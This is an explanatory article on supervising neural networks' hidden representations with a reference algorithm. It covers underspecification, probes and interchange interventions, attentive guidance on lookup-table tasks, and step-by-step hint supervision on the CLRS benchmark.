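# Training a neural network's hidden representations to follow a human-specified algorithm

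## Why right answers do not fix the computation inside

A neural network usually learns from example inputs paired with correct outputs. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the correct ones, but doesn't specify how the network should compute them. Some training methods constrain this computation with a second signal, which pushes the numbers inside the network towards a procedure that a person has written beforehand, called the reference algorithm. It might be a textbook sorting algorithm, or a radiologist's routine of checking for bone spurs before grading an arthritic knee.

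### Layers, attention and loss

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting list on. Training adjusts the weights in those sums. The lists between input and output are the network's hidden representations. Anyone running the network can print them, but they are hard to interpret. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes single units that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts.

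Attention is a layer that moves information between positions in the input, such as the words of a sentence. For each position, the network scores every position it could draw on, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the positions' contents. A share near one means nearly all the incoming information comes from one position. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, alternate attention with layers that process each position separately.

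The loss measures how wrong the network is. When the network chooses among options, a common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Only the loss guides this process. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out, two internal features that lower the loss equally well are equally good choices as far as training is concerned.

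### One output, many procedures

Different sorting algorithms reach the same answer by different steps. Take the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7. Insertion sort builds up a sorted stretch from the left. When it reaches the 3, it exchanges it with the 6, then with the 4, then compares it with the 2 and stops. Selection sort looks for the smallest number still out of place, so it exchanges the 3 directly with the 4, giving 2, 3, 6, 4, 7, and then exchanges the 4 with the 6. A bubble sort sweeping from the left makes the same two exchanges as insertion sort on this list, but it compares the 6 with the 7 in between. All three finish with 2, 3, 4, 6, 7. They also agree on every other list, so a loss on the final answer is the same for all three, however much training data is used.

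The network may also have learned none of them. If every training list is a shuffle of the numbers 1 to 5, a network could put each number in the place that matches its value, the 3 in third place and the 5 in fifth, without comparing any numbers. It would get every training list right but fail on 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, where the 3 belongs second. This method is a shortcut, an unintended computation that gives right answers on the training data. More generally, Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* that a finite set of input-output pairs fits many descriptions, from a memorised table to a short general rule.

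The standard name for this problem is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term to any training process that could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions fit. They also distinguish it from the more familiar problem of misleading data. If the data alone were at fault, two networks with the same design and data should share the same defects. When training is underspecified, changing only the random starting point can make them behave differently in use.

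An out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs that differ systematically from the training inputs, can expose the shortcut because its answers eventually go wrong. But insertion sort and selection sort both sort every input correctly, so no test of outputs can distinguish them, and telling them apart requires examining the computation inside the network.

### Adding a penalty on the inside

The methods that train the inside share one recipe:

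total loss = task loss + λ × internal loss

The task loss is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The internal loss is an auxiliary loss that measures how far something inside the network lies from what the reference algorithm prescribes there. The designer picks λ, the weight on the internal loss. If λ is zero, training ignores the reference algorithm. Larger values bring the network's internals closer to it but may reduce accuracy. Fel and colleagues derive the same sum from the problem of finding, among the networks that do the task well, one whose internal violation stays below a set tolerance. They add that a finite λ need not enforce this constraint exactly. Training lowers the sum, which can become small enough while the internal part remains high.

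The internal loss needs targets, and the easiest source is the reference algorithm. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, programmed thirty textbook algorithms, four of them for sorting, so that each run records its intermediate states along with its input and output. They call these records hints. Each hint is the correct value of one of the algorithm's variables at one step. For insertion sort, the hints include the current order of the elements and the two positions that the algorithm is working on. For bubble sort, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) describes them as the current order and the two elements last compared, and for quicksort, *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) gives the left and right pointers as examples. The choice of variables matters because, on the list above, insertion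 sort and left-to-right bubble sort would produce the same record of the order, and only the recorded positions would distinguish them. Some algorithms also do not fit a given format. Veličković and colleagues left out merge sort because it needs working memory that does not belong to any element of the input.

Where no program can compute the intermediate values, people have to label them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses knee x-rays for which radiologists had assessed ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and bird photographs annotated with attributes like wing colour. Such labels cost money and contain mistakes. They also specify less of the algorithm than a sorting program does, because they define which intermediate values the network should compute before it answers but not how it should compute them.

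### Reading a value and changing it

To compare a network with a reference algorithm, researchers have to find the algorithm's variables in the network's hidden representations. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a hidden representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts each word's part of speech from the network's hidden representations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the representations encode that information. The probe should be simple, because a powerful one may succeed by computing the property itself, even if the network never made it explicit.

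A network may encode information without using it. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) stress in *Amnesic Probing* that this is no evidence for or against the network using it. To test for use, experimenters intervene on the hidden representation while the network runs and observe the output. One intervention is deletion. If a probe reads a property along a direction w, the experimenter subtracts from the hidden representation h its component along w, leaving h − (h·w / w·w) w, and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. The other is a swap, called an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input (the source) and records the value of some internal part, then runs it on another input (the base) with that part overwritten by the recorded value. Making the same swap in the reference algorithm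 gives the output that the network should produce.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a case small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output true only if both are true. It has two hidden values:

A = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input

B = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

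In the reference algorithm, A holds the first input, B holds the second, and the output is true when both inputs are true. The network outputs true when its values for A and B add up to more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always correct. A probe would not reveal a problem either, because A is at least 0.45 when the first input is true and at most 0.05 when it is false, so a cut-off between those values reads the first input perfectly.

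If the base input is (false, true) and we overwrite A with its value from (true, false), the reference algorithm outputs true, because A and B are now both true. The network adds 0.45 and 0.5 to get 0.95, and outputs false. Each hidden value also depends slightly on the other input, and the sum clears the threshold only when both of these extra contributions are present. There are 32 possible swaps (two hidden values times sixteen ordered pairs of inputs), and the network gives the wrong output after six of them. The interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the reference algorithm's, is therefore 81.25%.

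No real input produces A = 0.45 together with B = 0.5, so the result is not a forecast of errors in use. But it does show that the network's internal computation only roughly matches the reference algorithm, in which two separate facts combine at the end.

A network can also represent information that its output does not depend on. Koh and colleagues consider a network with one branch that predicts clinical concepts and another that predicts the arthritis grade. The first branch may be excellent at spotting bone spurs, yet if a doctor changes its "bone spur" value from yes to no, the grade stays the same. Sometimes the designer wants information to go unused. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a model that screens résumés may represent the applicant's gender as long as its decision does not depend on it. If deleting information leaves the output unchanged, that does not prove the network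 wasn't using it. As Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another path.

### Where the signal attaches

The internal loss can attach to a network at four points, and the choice of point affects how much the loss trains the network to use the information it encodes.

The first thing that can be supervised is the network's attention. Hupkes and colleagues compare the network's attention weights with those the procedure specifies. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the weight on the correct input position, averaged over output steps. This controls where information comes from but does not directly constrain what later layers do with it, so a network can attend to the right word and still compute the wrong result from it.

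A designer can also supervise what can be read from the network's hidden representation, which is how hints are usually used. A small readout predicts each hint from the hidden representation, and its errors are added to the loss. Geiger and colleagues liken this to probing in which the probe may alter the network. In a feedforward network, the added loss adjusts only the weights before the point where the hint is read. It therefore encourages the network to encode the hints but does not ensure that later layers use them. Networks for algorithmic tasks often feed the predicted hints back in at the next step, which makes the network more likely to use them, but the rest of the hidden representation is also passed on and may be enough to produce the answer without them.

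A stricter arrangement is the concept bottleneck, in which one part of the network turns the input into named concepts and a second part computes the answer from those concepts alone. The architecture thus enforces some of what other methods enforce through the loss. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) requires the readable components to lie on the path to the output, so that modifying them changes it, and uses this requirement to distinguish models with built-in transparency from models that people explain afterwards. It is harder to guarantee that the values in the bottleneck mean only what their labels suggest.

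The last option is to train on what happens when an internal value is changed, which directly targets how the network uses that value. The designer first decides which part of the network stands for which variable of the reference algorithm. Training then performs interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the one computed for a different input, and penalises the network whenever its output after a swap differs from the algorithm's output after the same swap. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches zero over all pairs of inputs, the chosen parts play the same causal role in the network as the variables do in the algorithm. In practice, training samples only some of the pairs, and Geiger and colleagues do not expect the loss to reach zero.

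### What the extra signal is for

Veličković and colleagues argue that a network that really carried out the reference algorithm might combine the strengths of classical algorithms and neural networks. Classical algorithms work on inputs of any size, people can prove them correct, and each of their steps has a meaning. Neural networks can handle raw data that classical algorithms can't, but they are hard to interpret and unreliable outside the range of their training. A network that followed the algorithm would be easier to understand, because a person could reason about a short procedure instead of a mass of numbers. It would also be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, because a rule learned on lists of sixteen numbers should still work on lists of sixty-four if the network only has to apply it more often.

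A network can give right answers without using the algorithm it was trained to follow. If it received hints from insertion sort but learned selection sort, it would be perfectly reliable, but anyone who assumed it used insertion sort would be mistaken. A network that faithfully followed a flawed procedure would be easy to understand but would still give wrong answers.

Many computations give the right answers, and the main worry is that many of those will also satisfy whatever internal check the designer adds. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) observed in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* that, even with hints at every step, a network can have the sorted list ready long before insertion sort would have finished. A monitor, meaning any detector of what a network is representing or doing, may also stop working once it is used as a training signal. A low internal loss is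 therefore weak evidence that the network follows the reference algorithm. Better evidence comes from checks not used in training, such as longer inputs, a newly trained probe, or swaps of hidden activations at places the loss did not cover.

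## Supervising where the network looks: attentive guidance

Attention is a natural place to attach an internal loss because its weights show where information comes from. If the reference algorithm reads its input in a known order, that order determines which weight should be large at each step. Researchers had already supervised attention in machine translation and visual question answering (answering questions about an image) when Hupkes and colleagues introduced a training method called attentive guidance in 2018. They used it to test whether correct attention makes a network solve a problem part by part instead of memorising whole cases.

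### One step of the loss

Their networks are recurrent, a design common before transformers. An encoder reads the input one symbol at a time and produces a hidden representation at each position. A decoder then writes the output one symbol at a time, and at every step attention gives it a weighted average of the encoder's representations.

The main task comes from *Memorize or generalize?* (Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, 2018). A lookup table turns each of the eight 3-bit strings into a 3-bit string, and no two strings share a result. Given the input "001 t2 t1", the network should look up 001 in table t2, then look up the result in table t1. If t2 turns 001 into 000 and t1 turns 000 into 011, the network should output 001, 000, 011, which is a copy of the starting string followed by the intermediate and final results. Counting input positions from 0, the attention targets are 0, 1, 2, so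 the network should attend to the starting string while copying it and to each table's name while applying that table.

The attention loss is the cross-entropy between target and computed attention:

attention loss = (1/T) × Σₜ Σᵢ −a(i,t) log â(i,t)

Here T is the number of output steps, â(i,t) is the weight the network puts on position i at step t, and a(i,t) is the target, which is 1 at the correct position and 0 everywhere else. The zeros remove every term except the one for the correct position.

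At the second step, the network should write 000 and attend to t2. If its attention weights are 0.2 on 001, 0.7 on t2 and 0.1 on t1, the penalty is −log 0.7, or 0.36. If the weights on the correct positions at the first and third steps are 0.9 and 0.5, their penalties are 0.11 and 0.69, and the average over the three steps is 0.39. Training then adjusts the scores that determine the weights, each in proportion to the gap between its target and its weight. At the second step, it raises t2's score by 0.3 units and lowers the scores of 001 and t1 by 0.2 and 0.1.

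To apply t2, the network must attend to it and also have the string to look up, 001. It can get 001 from its own previous output, which the decoder feeds back in, or from the encoder's representation at the position of t2, because the encoder reads 001 before t2. The attention loss is the same either way, so a correct attention pattern doesn't determine which source the network uses.

### Known tables in new combinations

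Hupkes and colleagues generated eight random tables, which give 64 ordered pairs, and trained networks on single tables and on some of the pairs. They tested the networks on three kinds of held-out example. The easiest kind uses pairs from the training set, but with starting strings that were left out of training for that pair. A harder kind uses eight pairs that never appeared in training, although their tables did appear in other pairs. The hardest kind uses pairs containing t7 or t8, two tables that appeared in training only on their own.

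The guided and unguided networks had the same design, and both trained on the full output sequence, including the intermediate result. Because both received this step-by-step signal, comparing them isolates the effect of the attention loss.

The unguided networks were almost perfect on the training data but never averaged above 30% on the held-out data, whatever their size or type of attention. Liška and colleagues had trained many unguided networks from different random starting points, and a small proportion reached partly compositional solutions, meaning that they reused the tables as separate parts. An ordinary recurrent network can therefore represent such a solution, but training without guidance seldom finds one. With guidance, the networks were nearly perfect on new starting strings and did well on new pairs. They did slightly worse on t7 and t8, where some runs did not score perfectly.

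Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with five networks of each kind and separated out the pairs that combine t7 and t8 with each other. The table gives the average share of fully correct output sequences, with the range over the five runs in brackets.

| Test | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| New starting strings for known pairs | 21% (20–23) | 100% |
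| New pairs of tables seen in other pairs | 22% (16–25) | 100% |
| Pairs with one table seen only on its own | 5% (3–7) | 93% (85–98) |
| Pairs of two tables seen only on their own | 2% (0–6) | 87% (69–97) |

Results vary far more between groups than between runs. But the guided runs' results differ on the last test, so some networks learned a more general procedure than others even with the same attention targets.

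Hupkes and colleagues also tried a symbol-rewriting task, in which a network replaces each input symbol with three output symbols from that symbol's own alphabet. The attention target for each output is the position of the input symbol it came from, so a three-symbol input has the targets 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Training inputs had five to ten symbols and no repeats. The tests included inputs with repeats, shorter inputs (up to four symbols) and longer ones (eleven to fifteen). Over 50 training runs, the guided networks were considerably more accurate across the test sets and varied less from run to run, but they didn't completely solve the task, and this time they overfitted too. The absolute scores are also a little inflated, because the validation set used to decide when to stop training had repeats and lengths from three to twelve, so examples unlike the training data influenced which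 networks were kept. The guided and unguided networks both had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

### When the attention itself fails

A guided network puts nearly all its attention on one position at a time, while an unguided network spreads it out. The improvement from guidance depends on where the network attends, not only on how sharply. When Hupkes and colleagues forced unguided networks to attend sharply, without telling them where, they did not find similar improvements.

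As the chains of tables grew longer, the guided networks' attention became more diffuse and their accuracy dropped rapidly. To find out whether the rest of the network was also failing, Hupkes and colleagues replaced the computed attention with the correct attention while the network ran. The networks then performed perfectly almost every time on both tasks, even for very long chains.

This result is good evidence that the networks use their attention, because changing it changed the output as the reference algorithm predicts. The reference algorithm moves one table to the right after each lookup, whatever the length of the input. The guided networks learned the lookups well enough to reuse them, but they moved through the input correctly only near the lengths they had trained on. When the experimenters supply the correct attention, they do this part of the algorithm for the network. Hupkes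 and colleagues suggest that two separate models, one for the outputs and one for the attention pattern, might suit the method better.

### Inside a guided network

Guided and unguided networks share the same design, so Baan and colleagues could compare their internal representations directly. They trained probes to predict from the encoder's units which table it was processing. With all 512 units available, probe accuracy was similar, at 98% for the unguided networks and 100% for the guided ones, but the guided networks concentrated the information in fewer units. To reach 95% of its full accuracy, the probe needed 35 units on average in an unguided network and 2 in a guided one.

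The gap in accuracy was much wider in the decoder. Baan and colleagues probed its gates, which control how much old information a recurrent network keeps and how much new information it takes in. A probe could identify the current table perfectly from the gates of guided decoders, but with only about 50% accuracy from those of unguided decoders. Always guessing the most common table would give 12.5%. So guided and unguided encoders both represent the current table, but that information clearly reaches the part that computes the answer only in the guided networks.

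They also exchanged trained parts between the networks. These swaps move weights, whereas an interchange intervention moves the values a network computes on a particular input. After each swap, they froze the inserted part and retrained the rest of the receiving network in its usual way. Guided networks averaged 82% on the hardest pairs before the exchange, but fell to 17% with an unguided encoder and 12% with an unguided decoder. Unguided networks stayed at 2% when given a guided encoder or decoder, so ordinary training did not find the other half of the solution even when it started with one half.

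Baan and colleagues found that replacing the guided decoder's recurrent weights with those of an unguided network raised accuracy to 91%. They suggest that the attention loss may be a poor training signal for some parts of the network, and perhaps should not reach every part. They also removed all but the 5% most strongly connected units from the encoder and decoder. Accuracy fell to 12%, but 20 further rounds of training brought it to 92.5%, higher than the original network's. A network with about 26 units in each half can therefore perform this well, although Hupkes and colleagues found that small networks don't learn to generalise well even with guidance.

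Overall, guidance made these networks more modular, and so easier to study. The two-unit result by itself is evidence only about what the encoder encodes. The retrained small networks are stronger evidence about what the task requires, but retraining may have moved functions into units that did not perform them before.

### Getting the pattern without labels

Attentive guidance needs a person to label the correct attention for every training example, which is easy for lookup tables and often impossible for natural data. *Transcoding compositionally* (Korrel, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) drops these labels and changes the architecture in a way that largely forces the network to work part by part. Its design, seq2attn, places a third recurrent network between the encoder and decoder to produce the attention, selecting a single input position at each step. The decoder then receives the embedding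 of the symbol at that position, which is the list of numbers that represents the symbol before any context is mixed in. The decoder also starts from a fixed state instead of the encoder's summary of the whole input.

These restrictions remove one of the routes that attentive guidance still allows. When the decoder attends to t2, it receives only t2, so the string to look up has to come from its own earlier outputs. Over ten runs, seq2attn scored 100% on all three held-out tests. Ordinary networks scored 38% on new starting strings, 43% on new pairs and 8% on the tables seen only on their own in training.

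Korrel and colleagues then added the components to an ordinary network in different combinations. Sharp attention alone again did not help, with 34%, 39% and 8% on the three tests. Passing on embeddings instead of hidden representations worked far better, with 83%, 85% and 31%. No partial combination matched the full design. The design without sharp attention averaged 67% on each test, and the spread fits two perfect runs and one complete failure. Sharp attention therefore seems to make the full design reliable.

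The design also made errors easy to diagnose. Korrel and colleagues used SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump after walk left twice" into sequences of actions. They trained networks on commands that included "around left" but never "around right", then tested them on "jump around right". Ordinary networks got 0.3% correct and seq2attn got 36%. Seq2attn's attention patterns showed the main cause of its remaining errors. "Around" had appeared only with "left" in training, and the network produced a left turn whenever it attended to "around" but the correct output when it attended to "right". Both designs reached about 95% once training included all 1,100 commands containing "look around right", but seq2attn needed far fewer to get close. With 16 such commands, it was about 5 percentage points below its peak, while the ordinary networks were about 50 points below theirs and needed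 512 commands to reach it.

### Does attention reveal what the network uses?

Korrel and colleagues could identify errors by looking at the attention because of how they built the network. Researchers have disputed whether this is possible in ordinary networks since Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that it mostly isn't. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

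Neither held consistently for recurrent text classifiers. One network had classified a film review as negative with much of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed attention weights that favoured "was" instead, kept the rest of the network fixed, and got effectively the same prediction. They also measured how well attention agreed with the effect of small changes to each word, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For sentences from film reviews, agreement averaged about 0.4 in recurrent networks and 0.69 in simpler networks that process each word separately. For newsgroup posts, the averages were about 0.1 and 0.65.

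This contrast matters for attentive guidance because a recurrent encoder mixes information from other words into every position, so a weight on a position is not simply a weight on the word there. In the simpler networks, where attention tracks importance much better, each weight applies only to the word at its position, as it does in seq2attn.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, and so had not shown that any trained network would produce them. They also tested whether the tasks needed attention by making all the weights equal. On news topics the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 out of 1, and they concluded that attention does not explain a model's predictions on a task that doesn't need it.

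For the remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make predictions similar to an ordinary network's while using attention as different as possible. They found such networks, though the attention differed less than the hand-made weights had. They then gave the attention weights to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the ordinary network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the altered network's weights. Ordinary attention therefore contains information about which words matter. On one of the two medical datasets, however, the altered weights worked just as well as the ordinary ones (0.932 against 0.931).

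Later work has not settled whether attention explains a model's behaviour. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) review studies on both sides in *Is Attention Explanation?* and find that the answer depends on the task. Some evidence suggests that attention is a poor guide to which words matter, since deleting the words it ranks highest changes a classifier's decision less often than deleting the words ranked highest by gradient-based measures. Other evidence supports attention as an explanation, such as the finding that particular attention units in transformers follow grammatical relations like the one between a verb and its object. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

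Wiegreffe and Pinter's altered networks were, in effect, trained with attention supervision toward a different target. A network's attention can be trained to look acceptable while its prediction still depends on other inputs. The case for attentive guidance on lookup tables therefore depends more on the networks' accuracy on unseen combinations and the effect of replacing their attention than on the attention patterns. These results show that attention determines which table the networks apply, but they don't show where the networks get the string to look up.

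### Attention supervision in transformers

Each layer of a transformer contains many attention units, called heads, that work in parallel, so the designer also has to decide which heads to supervise. Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, chose them by experiment. They ranked 128 heads in Qwen3.5-4B, a model that takes images and text and writes out its reasoning before answering, by how strongly each head attends to the part of an image that a question is about. Switching off the top four reduced accuracy by 13.2 percentage points more than switching off four random heads in the same layers, which shows that the model uses these heads even before any supervision.

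They then trained the top ten heads. When the model's reasoning mentions an annotated object, such as a kite, the loss compares each head's attention to the kite's region with its attention to an equally large piece of background, and penalises the head for attending more to the background. Accuracy on three sets of questions about small details rose from 74.1% to 76.6%. Some of that gain comes from the additional training itself. When models with and without the attention loss received the same further training on answers, the attention loss accounted for 1.8 points.

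Wang and colleagues also measured how each training signal changed these heads' attention. The reward for correct answers moved it towards the right region in only two of eight groups of sampled answers, while the attention loss did so in all eight. So rewarding correct answers left this part of the computation largely unspecified, much as the output loss did in the lookup-table networks.

The choice of heads may explain some less encouraging results. A rival method that supervises attention averaged over all the heads in a layer reached 73.6% in the same comparison, slightly below the untrained model, although it differs in other ways too. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised attention to short grammatical words and punctuation in every head of four small language models, without retraining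 them. That attention rose by 16–24% where they measured it, yet two models did not improve, one improved at short distances and got worse at long ones, and one seemed to get worse overall. These results fit the view that extra attention helps only where the model does something useful with it, but the evidence is modest, since they confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran the two LLaMA models with only two random seeds.

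In image models, too, better attention does not always improve accuracy. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains image classifiers to concentrate their attention on the object. "Attention" here is a heatmap computed from the network's sensitivity to each region, not a set of attention weights. The paper distinguishes alignment, whether attention falls on the right region, from faithfulness, whether it influences the decision. For a vision transformer classifying pet photographs, the overlap between heatmap and object was 80%, against 3% with a method that takes its target regions from another model. Faithfulness improved by over 35% compared with recent methods, but accuracy on new images was only "improved or comparable".

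The targets in this recent work come from several sources. *ChartGaze* (2025) uses recordings of where people look when they read charts, and this raised a small model's score from 65.4 to 67.9. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) builds its target maps automatically. For text, *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) derives its targets from how the task result responds to different words. *OISD* (2026) uses the attention of a language model's final layer as the target for an earlier layer. Training strengthens the match between the two layers after good answers and weakens it after bad ones.

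*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) trains a language model's attention to match a teacher's. The average score fell as the weight of the internal loss increased, from 34.0 at a weight of 0.5 to 32.9 at 1 and 31.8 at 2.

Unlike the work of Hupkes and colleagues, none of these studies takes its targets from the steps of an algorithm. Their gains are evidence that attention supervision can help large models find relevant information. They do not test whether it can also make a transformer follow a written procedure and keep following it on longer inputs.

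## Supervising each step with hints from the algorithm

Neural algorithmic reasoning trains a network to carry out a textbook algorithm by comparing the network's internal state with the algorithm's state after every step. The algorithm's states, called hints, specify what the network should have computed by each step, whereas attentive guidance specifies only where the network should attend.

### One processor, applied repeatedly

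The networks are graph networks. A graph is a set of nodes, such as the junctions on a road map, with edges joining some of them. A graph network keeps a hidden representation for each node. For sorting, each number in the list is a node with two inputs, its value and its position.

The standard design, which Veličković and colleagues use, has three parts. Encoders turn the inputs and the current hints into hidden representations. In the processor, each node then sends messages to other nodes, combines the messages it receives (usually by keeping the largest value in each dimension) and computes its new representation from the result. Decoders read the next hints from the new representations and, after the last step, the answer. The processor uses the same weights at every step, so a longer list needs more steps but no new weights.

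Breadth-first search fits this design well. From a starting node, it marks every node one edge away as reached, then every node two edges away, and so on. At each step, a node becomes reached if any of its neighbours already is. If 1 means reached and 0 means not reached, the network can apply this rule in one round of messages by taking the maximum over each node's neighbours. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), an early study of step-by-step supervision, found that networks combining messages by their maximum generalised best on this search and on a shortest-path algorithm.

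Sorting takes more work to translate into hints because the network doesn't move any numbers. The hint represents the current order with pointers. Each number points to the one before it, and the first number points to itself. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the 3 starts out pointing to the 6. After insertion sort puts the 3 in its place, the 3 points to the 2, the 4 points to the 3 and the 7 points to the 6.

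The textbook algorithm compares the 3 with the 6, the 4 and the 2 in turn. Veličković and colleagues record the whole insertion as one step, because a network in which every node receives messages from every other can find the right place in a single round of messages. They tried to make each hint predictable from the previous ones in one such round.

### Training on every step

Mylonas and Spyropoulos write the usual loss as

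total loss = output loss + Σₜ hint lossₜ

where t runs over the algorithm's steps. A pointer is a choice among nodes, so its loss is the usual logarithmic one. Other hints, such as yes-or-no markers, have losses of their own.

The network's predicted hints become inputs to its next step, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong. Teacher forcing avoids this during training by replacing the predictions with the correct hints. After training, however, the network has only its own predictions to work from. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors that it never corrects, it would complete insertion sort without a mistake 86% of the time on sixteen numbers, which takes about 15 recorded steps, and 53% of the time on sixty-four, which takes about 63. Veličković and colleagues compromise by supplying the correct hints with probability 0.5 at each step during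 training, which gives the network some practice with its own errors.

Their CLRS benchmark takes its name from the initials of the people who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Its thirty algorithms cover sorting, searching, graphs, strings, geometry and dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller subproblems. For each algorithm, networks train on 1,000 runs with inputs of 16 nodes and are tested on inputs of 64 nodes. Of the first five designs, the one that did best on 16 nodes scored above 90% on nearly every algorithm at that size, but at 64 nodes it averaged 45% overall and only 12% on sorting. The best average of any design at 64 nodes was 51%. The networks had some help in reaching these scores, because they were given the number of steps the reference algorithm takes.

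Veličković and colleagues regard hints as fundamental to progress because inputs and outputs alone may not identify the algorithm. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. On a tree, a graph without loops, breadth-first and depth-first search produce the same final pointers but visit the nodes in a different order, which hints would show.

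### Networks that do better without hints

But when Mahdavi and colleagues trained three of the benchmark's designs with and without hints, all three averaged higher scores on the larger inputs when trained without hints. The table gives averages over all thirty algorithms and three training runs.

| Design | With hints | Without hints | Algorithms on which no hints did better |
|---|---|---|---|
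| Message passing between all nodes | 51.0 | 60.0 | 22 of 30 |
| Pointer graph network | 52.3 | 57.0 | 20 of 30 |
| Graph attention network | 44.7 | 49.5 | 16 of 30 |

The pointer graph network normally uses hints to decide which nodes exchange messages. Without hints, its nodes exchange no messages on tasks that have no graph of their own, yet its average score still rose.

A low score on large inputs doesn't always mean that the network learned the wrong procedure. CLRS describes positions as evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, so the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph have positions between 0 and 0.25. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a network with perfect scores on ordinary 16-node graphs failed at depth-first search on these 16-node pieces, even though they were no larger than the training graphs and only the position labels had changed.

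In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova studied how well a network can do without hints if it is designed for that kind of training. Removing hints normally also removes the loop that decodes them and feeds them back, so the network does less computation at each step. They kept the loop but didn't supervise its contents. They also removed the position labels wherever the answer doesn't depend on them. The resulting networks did better than networks trained with hints in the standard way on 14 of 18 algorithms.

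For sorting, an additional loss pulls together the representations of lists with the same relative order, such as 2, 4, 6, 3, 7 and 1, 5, 8, 3, 9. Any algorithm that sorts by comparing numbers takes the same steps on both lists, so the loss doesn't favour one of these algorithms over another. Adding it raised the score from 90.7 to 98.7, then the best result on the benchmark's sorting tasks.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also read out the networks' predictions after every step on lists of 64 numbers. The network trained without hints had almost all its final pointers within the first few steps, which suggests it processed many numbers in parallel. The hint-trained network kept some of insertion sort's order but did not connect its intermediate pointers well with its final answer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that such a network may learn to predict the hints separately from sorting. The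 score of the network without hints stayed between 89.7 and 91.1 whether the number of steps came from insertion sort, bubble sort, quicksort or heapsort, as one would expect if most of the sorting happens early.

### Using hints to mark what is irrelevant

Predicting hints is only one way to use them. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou et al., 2023) builds on the fact that an algorithm often takes the same next step on different inputs. Bubble sort first compares and swaps the 2 and the 1 whether the list is 2, 1, 3 or 2, 1, 5, 3. The extra 5 is irrelevant to that step, so it should not affect how the network represents the step.

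Their method, Hint-ReLIC, makes an enlarged copy of each training input by adding nodes and edges that leave the chosen step unchanged. Suppose that depth-first search is about to make node 2 the parent of node 4. The network computes a representation for every possible parent of node 4, in the original graph and in the enlarged one. Leaving out some details, the main part of the loss is

−log [ exp(s(2, 2′)) / Σ exp(s(2, u′)) ]

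where s measures similarity, 2 stands for the correct parent in the original graph, 2′ for the same candidate in the enlarged graph, and u′ runs over the wrong candidates there. The loss is low when the two representations of the correct parent are alike and differ from all the others. This objective, with a further penalty on differences between the two graphs, replaces the usual hint loss. Bevilacqua and colleagues prove that if the network becomes fully invariant in this sense, irrelevant additions cannot change its prediction of the algorithm's next step.

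The table compares the approaches on 64-node inputs, using the same type of processor for each. For pointers, the score is the percentage the network gets right.

| Algorithm | No hints | Standard hints | Hint-ReLIC | Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 77.3 | 75.3 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 95.2 | 90.7 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
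| Bellman–Ford (shortest paths from one node) | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
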